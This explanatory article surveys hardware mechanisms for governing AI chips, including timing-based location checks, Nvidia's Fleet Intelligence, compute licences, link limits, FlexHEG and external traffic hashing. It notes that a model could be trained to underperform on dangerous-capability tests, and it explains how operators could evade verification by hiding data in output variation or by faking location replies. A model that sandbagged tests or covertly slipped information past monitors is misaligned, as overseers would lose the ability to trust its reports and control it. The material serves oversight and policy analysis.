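Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation. The previous generation, Ampere, lacks the necessary hardware, and no software update can add it. Updates can still add some functions to older chips. Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*, which carries a Reuters report from December 2025, says Nvidia planned to offer its location software first on Blackwell and was looking at options for Hopper and Ampere. However, smugglers have a strong incentive not to install such an update.

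Fingerprinting needs no special hardware, so it might work on older chips too. Someone would have to take those chips' first fingerprints after the sale, probably in person, because an owner who did it alone could register a different GPU.

New hardware will take years to replace the old. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms such as a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's computations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years. If chipmakers started now, that would be between 2032 and 2034. Ansari also warns that encryption built into hardware may become obsolete, and the chip would then have to be replaced.

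How much the older chips matter depends on what a government wants to prevent. The computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. At that rate, a stock of chips just large enough for today's biggest training run would supply only a sixteenth of the computing needed for the biggest run in two years. A government worried about a rival's most advanced models can therefore expect older chips to matter less over time. But CNAS expects that, as methods improve, developers will need fewer and less advanced chips to build a model with a particular dangerous ability, so older chips would become a bigger problem for a government trying to prevent such a model.

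## Can a chip prove where it is?

A chip that can sign messages can prove that it is within a certain distance of a known place, because its reply cannot travel faster than light. This is often enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to China. But the owner has to let the chip reply, and the reply does not show who is using the chip.

### Why GPS is a poor fit

GPS receivers, which phones use to find their position from satellite signals, would work badly on AI chips. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), data centres are full of metal and radio interference, which block the signals, and chip designers have very little room for an antenna.

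GPS is also easy to fake. Civilian signals aren't encrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. One group of researchers did this with equipment costing about $200, and another steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. Some receivers resist fake signals, but they need extra parts, such as several antennas, that probably won't fit on an AI chip. Encrypted GPS is reserved for military use.

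Devices can also estimate their position from internet addresses, wifi networks or phone masts. A researcher fooled one such system for less than $120. IAPS thinks these methods may be good enough for checking a company that would lose a lot by getting caught, but not for catching smugglers.

### Timing a reply

The method IAPS prefers uses ordinary servers, called landmarks, at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key, much as it does in attestation, and sends it back. The landmark stops the clock, checks the signature and uses the elapsed time to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

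The random number again rules out a reply prepared in advance. A computer that the owner left near the landmark would have to pass the number to the real chip and wait for the signature, which would add to the measured response time. The landmark can do all the timing, so the check doesn't depend on the chip's clock.

Let *t* be the time for the round trip, *p* the time the chip takes to prepare its reply, and *v* the speed of the signal. The distance *d* between the chip and the landmark then satisfies

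d ≤ v(t − p)/2

The formula divides by two because the signal goes out and comes back. In optical fibre, light travels about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip after 2 milliseconds. If the processing time is negligible, the chip is at most 200 km away, in Singapore or a nearby part of Malaysia or Indonesia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply through fibre in under 26 milliseconds.

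| Round trip | Farthest the chip could be, through fibre | Farthest at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 ms | 32 km (about 20 miles) | 48 km |
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |
| 200 ms | 20,000 km, or anywhere on Earth | Anywhere on Earth |

A smuggler in Shenzhen could delay a chip's reply, but this would only make the chip look farther from Singapore. Making it look nearer would require the signal to travel faster than light can in fibre. An owner might still delay replies from chips in permitted places to make them indistinguishable from smuggled ones. IAPS suggests setting a fixed time limit for replies. A reply that misses the limit does not rule out a forbidden location, whatever caused the delay.

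Assuming zero processing time is always safe, but a chip that takes 5 milliseconds to sign will then appear up to 500 km farther away than it is. If the landmark instead subtracts 5 milliseconds and the owner finds a way to get the signature in 1 millisecond, the chip could be 400 km beyond the calculated limit. IAPS leaves processing time out of its formula, which has the same effect as assuming zero.

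The signal speed is also an assumption. Radio and laser links can carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, although switching between fibre and laser at each end would use up some of the time saved. A landmark could use 300 km per millisecond to be safe, since nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, but every distance limit would then grow by half. Based on limited experiments with real connections, IAPS expects that chips near a landmark would often fail this stricter test, perhaps more than half the time.

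IAPS also warns about dark fibre, which is spare cable that a company can lease for its own traffic. IAPS estimates that a line of about 100 km, from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad to Gdansk in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. A private line avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet, so it could make a chip appear closer than it is if a system estimates distance from typical internet delays. The formula avoids this error because it already assumes a straight cable with no congestion.

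### Locating a chip or ruling out a country

With several landmarks, a verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the area where the circles overlap. IAPS cites recent methods with a median error below 10 km when there are plenty of well-placed landmarks. But these methods are easier to manipulate than a single distance limit. In a 2010 experiment, researchers added delays that shifted an estimated location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. In another, they took control of a third of the landmarks and shifted the estimate by about 700 km.

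An official enforcing export controls can check whether a chip could be in China without finding the building it is in. One fast reply from the chip to a trustworthy server outside China can show that it isn't there.

IAPS illustrates this with measured delays between cities, using the example of a Japanese company that installs a chip in Tokyo, where the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka and cannot be in China. If the company secretly resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds each way and the limit rises to 4,848 km. A circle of that radius also includes all of Japan, so the result does not prove that the chip is in China, but it gives officials a reason to ask where the chip is.

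The Tokyo chip narrowly passes. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same delay would give a limit of about 1,400 km, a circle that reaches into north-eastern China. Even the smaller circle touches North Korea, though IAPS thinks a chip there could hardly get such a fast connection. A landmark in Tokyo would remove most of the doubt.

Landmarks matter most near the borders of restricted countries. To show that a chip in Gdansk is not in Kaliningrad, a server in Gdansk would need a reply in less than 1 millisecond, including processing time. In western Europe or South America, far from restricted countries, a few landmarks could cover a whole region. IAPS recommends about one landmark for each large city in East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and eastern Europe, and estimates that several dozen worldwide would be enough to check that chips are not in restricted countries.

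Locating chips precisely would take a larger network. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates that good accuracy worldwide would require fewer than 500 landmarks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to IAPS a range of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The IAPS study itself estimated that the smaller network would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Even the highest of these figures is a small sum for a government or Nvidia.

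Estimates of accuracy vary as well. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying a Tech Times article, reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles at best. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, estimates about 50 miles. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back through fibre, so to achieve that accuracy the chip would need a landmark in the same metropolitan area and an almost direct connection to it. Either figure would usually be enough to identify the country, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

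### From prototype to product

Nvidia's H100 can already do most of what timing-based location checks require. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips that used Google Cloud Run servers as the landmarks, so whoever ran a real scheme could rent much of the network instead of building it. The demonstration does not show that the method would work against an owner trying to defeat it.

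The remaining work on the chip is mainly software. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer now at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update, which would not take much work. The work could take as little as six months, according to an IAPS estimate in Transformer. Redesigning the chip would typically take two to three years.

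Timing also compares well with other ways of checking where chips are. In a CSET report, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared it with other geolocation methods, inventory software, and inspections in person, by video and by mail. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only timing and physical inspections met all four criteria.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and timing checks. Timing checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This is strong evidence that timing is cheaper across a wide range of assumptions. It is weaker evidence of how many smugglers would evade the checks, because nobody has tried them on a large scale against people with a reason to cheat. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra cost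 could deter some smugglers, but that it is impossible to know exactly how much.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software would be an optional update for customers and would use the GPUs' confidential-computing features.

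Nvidia announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, the same month. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia confirmed the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but declined to say whether it could prevent smuggling.

Most of what the tool measures has little to do with location. According to Converge Digest, a small program called an agent runs on the server containing the GPUs and sends data to a service in Nvidia's cloud. The data includes the GPUs' usage, power draw, temperature and memory errors, which operators can use to find idle or failing equipment. The tool also uses Nvidia's attestation software to check the GPUs' integrity.

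The tool determines location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). How reliable the result is depends heavily on how Nvidia combines the two. If Nvidia's own server times a signed reply, the delay puts a firm limit on how far away the chip can be. An address or place name reported by the agent is much weaker evidence, because the agent runs on a machine the owner controls. In CSET's comparison, inventory software failed on security.

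The chip's generation may matter too. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Hopper chips such as the H100 can also sign attestation reports, so the limitation is presumably in the tool rather than the chip. If so, Nvidia could extend support with an update. Until it does, no signature would tie the location the tool gives for an H100 to that particular chip.

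By November 2026 Nvidia was making the tool less voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. In a press release on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

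Nvidia says the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is roughly the number a leading developer might use to train a single model, and less than a quarter of the estimated number that smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said how many GPUs it has installed in total, so outsiders cannot work out what share the tool covers.

The release also gives no start date or list of covered chips, and it doesn't specify what will happen to a neocloud that refuses or whether BIS will receive any of the data outside an audit. Without a stated penalty, it is hard to judge how strong the requirement is. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell more chips to a company that switched the tool off, which would matter to a growing business but not to a shell company that already had the chips it wanted.

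The rule also covers only part of the market. It does not mention American cloud companies, or foreign firms that buy GPUs for their own use. Tavenner notes that a chip may pass from Nvidia through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can divert it at any of these points. A chip diverted before a neocloud installs it will not show up in the neocloud's Fleet Intelligence account.

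Honest customers may still welcome the tool if it makes chips easier to buy. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a regional base in Malaysia. He worried that the new US export rules would slow business with carefully vetted customers, but said the company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval. IAPS similarly argued that location checks in general might let the United States relax restrictions that now apply to whole countries.

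Privacy could be a harder problem for Fleet Intelligence than for a timing check, which reveals only roughly where a chip is. Fleet Intelligence's data on each GPU's usage and power draw could reveal a good deal about a cloud company's business, and foreign customers may not want an American firm to have it. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that operators can see what it collects, but their governments may still object because the data goes to a service that Nvidia runs.

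Fleet Intelligence is already deployed, and one company requires some of its customers to use it. No law currently requires it, though the Chip Security Act, still under negotiation in late November, would make timing one of several acceptable methods.

### What timing misses

The check fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because a reply then shows only where the key is. Tee and Happel hope to solve this problem with fingerprints.

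Keeping a chip offline is much easier, and some legitimate owners do it for security. The CAIS Action Fund suggests regular on-site audits of these owners' data centres. If a chip in Malaysia responds every week for a year and then stops, the silence can also be a clue, and someone can ask the owner why.

A chip that is where it is supposed to be will sometimes fail the check because of a poor connection. Networks route internet traffic according to commercial agreements, and the route is often indirect. IAPS found that an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A reply that slow could have come from anywhere on Earth. More landmarks would help, particularly inside data centres with good connections, but each has to be secure.

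Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. A Tech Policy Press article against chip tracking gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass the check in both cases. This gap is a particular problem for the neocloud rule, because neoclouds are in the business of renting GPUs to people elsewhere. If location checks make smuggling harder, more Chinese developers will probably rent instead. Stopping them would require checks on customers, which is the purpose of the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules.

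Tech Policy Press also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible on a large scale because it would need vast infrastructure and extensive international cooperation. This would be a good objection to tracking every chip continuously and working out what each one is doing, but it is much weaker against an occasional timing check, which needs far less equipment and does not try to identify the user.

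### What an imperfect check is good for

Supporters of timing checks accept most of these gaps. IAPS compares the check to a spam filter, which stops most junk mail even though skilled senders can evade it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than ones built into tamper-proof hardware. It argues that software checks would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

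The check could also help inspectors decide which chips to inspect. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and smugglers have moved 1,000 of them to China. An inspector who chose chips from the register at random would find about one in 100 missing. Suppose also that every smuggled chip fails the timing check, and so do 3 per cent of the others because of repairs or bad connections. Of the 3,970 chips that fail, about one in four is in China. If the smugglers learn to fake half their replies, about one in seven of the chips that fail is still in China.

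Inspectors visit buildings, so they would look for clusters of failures. Three late replies from a site with 5,000 chips probably mean a network fault, but 2,000 chips that stop replying in the same week warrant a visit. IAPS suggests recording how long each chip normally takes to reply, so that officials notice when the time suddenly changes, even if the new reply doesn't show where the chip has gone.

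Ignoring chips that pass would be a mistake. In the second version of the example, 500 smuggled chips are among the 96,530 with good results, and a smuggler who had learned to fake replies would be safer if nobody visited those sites. Inspectors would therefore need to keep making some random visits. Timing can produce thousands of leads a week at little cost, but a person still has to go and find the chip behind each one that looks serious. Inspectors would need enough staff to do this, and AI Frontiers describes BIS as badly underfunded.

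## Can a chip refuse to run work it is not licensed for?

A chip can refuse to run without a licence. Intel already sells processors with features that stay locked until the customer buys a digital key. But nobody has built an AI chip that can tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one, because both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions.

Most proposals therefore limit how much computing a chip does, or how many chips can work together, instead of what the computing is for. The assumption is that the most dangerous models take the most computing to train.

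### One chip's share of a large run

Governments already define large training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶.

Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the chip does about 10²¹ operations a month. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

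10²⁶ / 10²¹ = 100,000 chip-months.

A developer could finish it in one month with 100,000 chips or in four months with 25,000, while a single chip would need more than 8,000 years.

One chip's count therefore reveals very little about the size of the training run it worked on. Two chips may each have done 10²¹ operations last month, one as a tiny part of a record-breaking run and the other on a university project. To enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations, somebody has to know which chips worked on the same model and add up their counts.

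Developers can make this harder by splitting the work between sites. Ansari cites a RAND calculation about BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, its developers could have disguised the run as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. At the rate above, each job would occupy ten chips for a month, which few cloud companies would find unusual. If the developers had spread the jobs over several companies, the pattern would have been hard to detect unless the companies pooled their records. Banks face the same problem with customers who split a large payment to stay below a reporting limit, and some researchers suggest copying the international system for sharing rules against money laundering.

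### Licences that run out

O'Gara and colleagues describe an operating licence system with three parts: a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a small signed file that gives the chip's identity number, a serial number and the amount of work the chip may do. The issuer signs it with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a public key held in memory that nobody can rewrite. Because the file names one chip, the owner cannot use it on another. The chip also rejects any serial number lower than the last one it accepted, so the owner cannot go back to an old licence.

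The meter counts down as the chip works. When the count reaches zero, the throttle slows or stops the chip until the owner loads a new licence. The licence is a file that the owner can bring in by any route, so the scheme works in data centres with no internet connection.

Designers can choose what the meter counts:

| Quantity | What it mainly indicates |
|---|---|
| Floating-point operations | High-accuracy matrix arithmetic |
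| Data moved to and from memory | Handling of weights and training data |
| Data sent over links to other chips | Training or running one model on many chips |
| Energy or clock cycles | How hard the chip is working |

James Petrie, one of O'Gara's co-authors, prefers clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to count and fairly hard to falsify. But an owner could leave chips idle and save the unused licences for one big run. A secure clock would prevent this by also letting licences expire on a fixed date.

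Nvidia's H100 already counts most of the quantities in the table. But Nvidia built the counters to help programmers find faults, and users can reset them. A governance meter would have to keep its count when the power goes off. Flash memory can do that but wears out if the chip writes to it constantly, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour and adding a capacitor with enough energy for a final save if the power fails. For something that changes rarely, such as the number of licences used, the chip could record each change by burning out a tiny fuse.

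Ansari compares these counters with two more secure designs. The first would spread about 10,000 small blocks across the chip, each with its own meter and licence check. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against electrical snooping and interference. The second would put the meter in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure. Ansari would use the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and the enclosed processor for international rules.

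Whoever holds the signing key decides who can use the chips. That could be the manufacturer, a regulator or several governments together. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls. Companies never widely adopted it, partly because of privacy fears and partly because of technical weaknesses. A licensing key gives its holder no access to the chip's data, which should make it easier to accept, but a foreign buyer would still depend on the holder's goodwill.

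Licensing is well suited to controlling stolen and smuggled chips, because the issuer can decline to renew their licences. In the RAND design mentioned earlier, an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal speed. A group of 100,000 smuggled chips would then do the work of 1,000 and need more than eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

Licences that cap a chip's operations are a much cruder way to control a legitimate owner. A company with 100,000 chips needs 100,000 monthly licences of 10²¹ operations each to keep them busy, and it could spend the whole allowance on thousands of small jobs or on one run of 10²⁶. The issuer would have to attach conditions to control how the allowance is used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests renewing licences only after auditors have received evidence that the owner followed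 the rules in the previous period. Withholding a licence then serves as a penalty, but a separate mechanism has to supply the evidence.

Ansari says hardware-enforced licences still need research and development. The firmware version described earlier could come sooner, but the manufacturer would have to sign it.

### Limits on the links between chips

Chips training a large model together have to exchange data constantly. An H100 can send and receive about 900 gigabytes a second over its fast links. A government could therefore try to limit the size of training runs by limiting those links, without counting operations.

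O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. With a "fixed set", the manufacturer joins a group of chips into a pod. The chips communicate quickly with one another but very slowly with anything outside the pod. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the identity of the chips it exchanges data with and limits how many it accepts. A regulator or other trusted body holds the key needed to change that limit.

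The size of the pod determines what its owner can train. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, a pod of 1,000 chips would take about nine and a half months to do 10²⁵ operations and about eight years to do 10²⁶. A limit of 1,000 chips would make the larger run impractical but not the smaller one.

Broken chips are a practical problem for fixed sets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that one unexpected hardware failure occurs for every 50,000 hours of GPU use, based on Meta's records from training its Llama 3 models. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. The owner would need a quick way to admit replacements to a pod, and someone could try to cheat by using the same process to add extra chips.

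Encryption could enforce either version, because a chip without the right key could not read its neighbours' data. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) estimated that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. Nvidia has since built encrypted links into its newer chips to protect customers' data. Part of the necessary hardware therefore exists, but the customer currently decides which chips may connect.

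New training methods are a more serious threat to link limits. According to Ansari, the US agency in charge of export controls once asked for comments on limiting traffic outside a pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Sending all the weights once takes about two seconds at 900 gigabytes a second but 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second. That delay would cripple ordinary training, in which chips exchange updates at every step. But some newer methods let groups of chips work for long periods without exchanging updates. The groups that trained one model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. If the limit applied to each chip, a pod could also divide the 2,000 gigabytes among its chips and send everything much faster.

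The largest models that start-ups had trained across continents in this way had about 10 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models, and Ansari considers it unclear whether the methods can keep up. But the methods could make a link limit much weaker than it looks even if they worked less well than ordinary training. O'Gara and colleagues add that an attacker could tamper with a few chips and use them to pass results between pods. This would remove what is normally the main advantage of putting a limit in hardware, that an attacker has to defeat every chip separately.

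Ansari rates link limits inside chips as speculative. Limits on cluster size that use outside networking equipment are closer to being practical.

### A second processor that checks the rules

The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG, the sealed enclosure in which a second processor supervises the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this second processor the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through it. Because it is a general-purpose computer, its programmers could give it new rules after the chip had been sold.

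The processors could also add up work done by many chips. In the 2024 version of the proposal, each processor attaches a signed "receipt" to every intermediate result, showing how much computing went into it. The next chip's processor adds its own work and passes on a new receipt, so the finished model has a record going back to its random starting weights.

But simply adding the totals can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 3 units of work and sends the result to chips B and C. Each does 2 more units and sends its own result to D, which combines them with 1 unit of work. B and C both report a total of 5, so D would report 11, although the four chips did only 8 units. The receipts have to identify each piece of work so that D can count A's 3 units only once. In a real run with 100,000 chips and a vast number of exchanges, the record of this work could become enormous, and Petrie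 and colleagues listed keeping it compact among their open questions.

Once the processors have a reliable total, they can enforce a limit by refusing to combine results that would push the total past it. They can also sign a statement that training a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without revealing the exact number or how the developer trained it. A rival government that would never get to see the model might still accept such a statement.

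In principle, the processors could also enforce more complicated rules, such as requiring a test for dangerous abilities at intervals during training and stopping the run if the model scored too high. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do badly on the test, and that nobody knows how to prevent this reliably. They also suggest encrypting a model's weights so that only other FlexHEG chips can use them. This would help with the main weakness of open-weight models, which is that users can remove their safeguards, while still letting people run the models on their own machines. But only people with such chips could run them, and those who want open weights to study or change them would get much less from the release.

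The authority to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. A group could require, for example, that at least five of its seven members sign every change. The guarantee processor might require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if it didn't get one. An owner could then ignore a new rule for up to three months, which is long enough for 100,000 chips to do 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A shorter interval would reduce this delay but make more work for operators. To stop the group from imposing ever harsher rules, the 2024 report suggests a permanent right to return to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size alone.

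Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to build the system. Building it into the AI chip or its circuit board would be the most secure but would take years and need the chip designer's help. Another company could add it to existing hardware sooner, perhaps by replacing the card that connects the chip to the network. Firmware or ordinary software would be faster still, but both would depend on the machine's existing, limited security.

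FlexHEG is still mostly a design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international mechanism to pause AI development, describes FlexHEGs as conceptual and recommends working on licences and fixed sets at the same time. The inventors are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support less sophisticated rules. In 2024, a related project was building a demonstration unit for less than $5,000, but the unit was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027. That now looks out of reach, because Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had yet fabricated the design or tested it against physical attacks.

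The plan's inventors first imagined chips that would check and enforce every rule automatically. By 2025 they had made enforcement optional. They thought the original design was unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's survey sorts twenty mechanisms by function, with seven for monitoring what chips do, six for verifying what their owners claim and seven for enforcing rules. It then assesses which would suit each of four political settings.

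| Setting | Mechanisms that fit well | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules within one country | Cloud companies' records, customer identity checks, recognising AI work from its computing patterns, reporting of large runs | Available or close |
| Agreement between two states | Location checks, attestation, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment | Mixed |
| Treaty with an inspection body | Metering on chips, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, physical inspection | Inspections available; the others need research |
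| Voluntary action by companies | Cloud companies' records and their control over who gets access | Available |

In "proof of training", a developer regularly saves copies of a model's weights during a run, along with a record of the data used. An inspector can later repeat short stretches of the training and check that they lead from one saved copy to the next. Existing versions are not provably secure, and nobody has a system that works for the largest runs at a reasonable cost.

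The mechanisms a treaty would need most are therefore the least developed, which is Ansari's main finding. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, without an expert panel or new tests, and they leave out the mechanisms' cost. Secret work by governments or chipmakers may also be further along. But the pattern is convincing, because companies already had commercial reasons, such as billing customers, to build most of the mechanisms in the "available" rows.

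Ansari also considers who might attack the controls. Companies trying to avoid fees or paperwork would mostly look for software flaws, which signed firmware can make much harder to exploit. Well-funded criminal groups could physically attack some chips. Against states, Ansari would rely on the tamper evidence discussed earlier.

Tamper evidence makes sense for meters and receipts, because an inspector who finds a broken seal knows not to trust the chip's records. It is much less useful for a licence or a limit meant to prevent a run. If a state broke open 100,000 chips and trained a forbidden model in a month, inspectors who arrived in the second month would find clear evidence of tampering, but the state would already have the model. Petrie and Aarne likewise consider tamper evidence enough for checking past work, but to guarantee future behaviour, they want the chip to disable itself when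 somebody opens the enclosure.

The report by O'Gara and colleagues came out of an August 2024 workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. O'Gara's group judged that adding to existing hardware looked more promising than changing the AI chip itself, because redesigned chips could take several years to reach production. They also found that many of the necessary parts, such as secure memory and tamper-detecting enclosures, already exist in other products. But much of this protection was designed for smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI chip uses hundreds of watts and has to be cooled through whatever encloses it. The group could not say how well the parts would resist an owner determined to defeat them, and recommended testing them before anyone relied on them.

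### Recording the traffic outside the chip

All these designs require rival governments to trust a processor that one of them or a company under its laws may have made. In a paper published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues avoid this by leaving the chips unchanged and recording everything that enters or leaves the data centre.

A device on every cable to the outside world would compute a hash of each batch of data, the same kind of short code that chips use to report their firmware. It would send only the hashes to the inspectors, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspectors would pick some of the hashes, and the operator would send the data behind them to a separate, closely guarded computing centre. The centre would check that the data matches the hashes, repeat the work the operator claims to have done, and compare the results.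 The inspectors would learn whether everything matched, but would never see the data.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Simple optical splitters send each side a copy of the signals, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered the hashes. The device also rewrites the unused parts of each message and evens out the timing, since an operator could hide information in either. When it needs random numbers, each side commits to a number in advance and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

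If the system works, inspectors can be confident that the results of undeclared work did not leave through the recorded cables. A company that secretly trained a model could not get the weights out of the building. The system doesn't directly stop the training, and it doesn't cover data centres that inspectors don't know about. It also depends on guards and sensors to make sure nobody carries out a disk or uses a hidden radio.

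The largest remaining gap is in the answers that AI models write. Running the same model twice on the same question can give slightly different text, so the checking centre has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per word fragment. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 fragments a second, could then leak

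200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, an operator could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully occupied and that the operator controls every answer. An operator who hid information by faking hardware failures could send only about 1,000 bits a day, and would need some 20 million years to send the same model.

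The gap would nearly close if the checking centre could repeat the work exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that widely used software for running models gives repeatable results, without slower settings, as long as the checker has the right details of how the original work ran. The operator would have to record these details, such as which requests the chip handled together. Even then, a very short message could get out, and that could be enough if, for example, a secret run had found the answer to a military question.

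Nobody has built the recording device yet. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a single data-centre link can carry 100 billion. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at the higher speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time. The operator of the 200,000-GPU data centre would also have to store roughly 7,000 terabytes a day before compression, if each word fragment leaves in a message of about 200 bytes. Cankaya and colleagues still expect this storage to be a negligible part of the data centre's cost.

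The method's main attraction is that it should work with any make of chip, including those already installed. It cannot block unlicensed work, but it could supply the evidence that a licensing scheme needs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a larger system of this kind, which tracks work from the operator's servers to the auditors' findings and also avoids relying on chips that both sides must trust.

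### Delay, efficiency and other chipmakers

Controls built into new chips will arrive slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for training leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the changeover would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari expects chip production to stay concentrated enough for governments to impose such controls until sometime between 2032 and 2036. A slow rollout could therefore take up most or all of that period.

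Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne think buyers would tolerate an increase of 1 or 2 per cent ordinarily, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation and 20 per cent if political leaders strongly supported the scheme. For a $3 billion cluster, those limits come to $30–60 million, $150 million and $600 million. These are design targets, and nobody has yet shown that a secure enclosure would meet them.

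More efficient algorithms are harder to deal with. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. Even on the optimistic estimate, FlexHEG chips could not have replaced the older ones by then. The 1,000-chip pod described above could then train the model in less than ten months. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would restrict more ordinary research.

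Developers can also get round a limit on training by using one model to teach another. Ansari describes a company that trains a large model, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Receipts would reveal this only if they also covered the computing used to produce the training data. Letting a model reason for longer when it answers a question can also improve its abilities, and a limit on training does not cover that.

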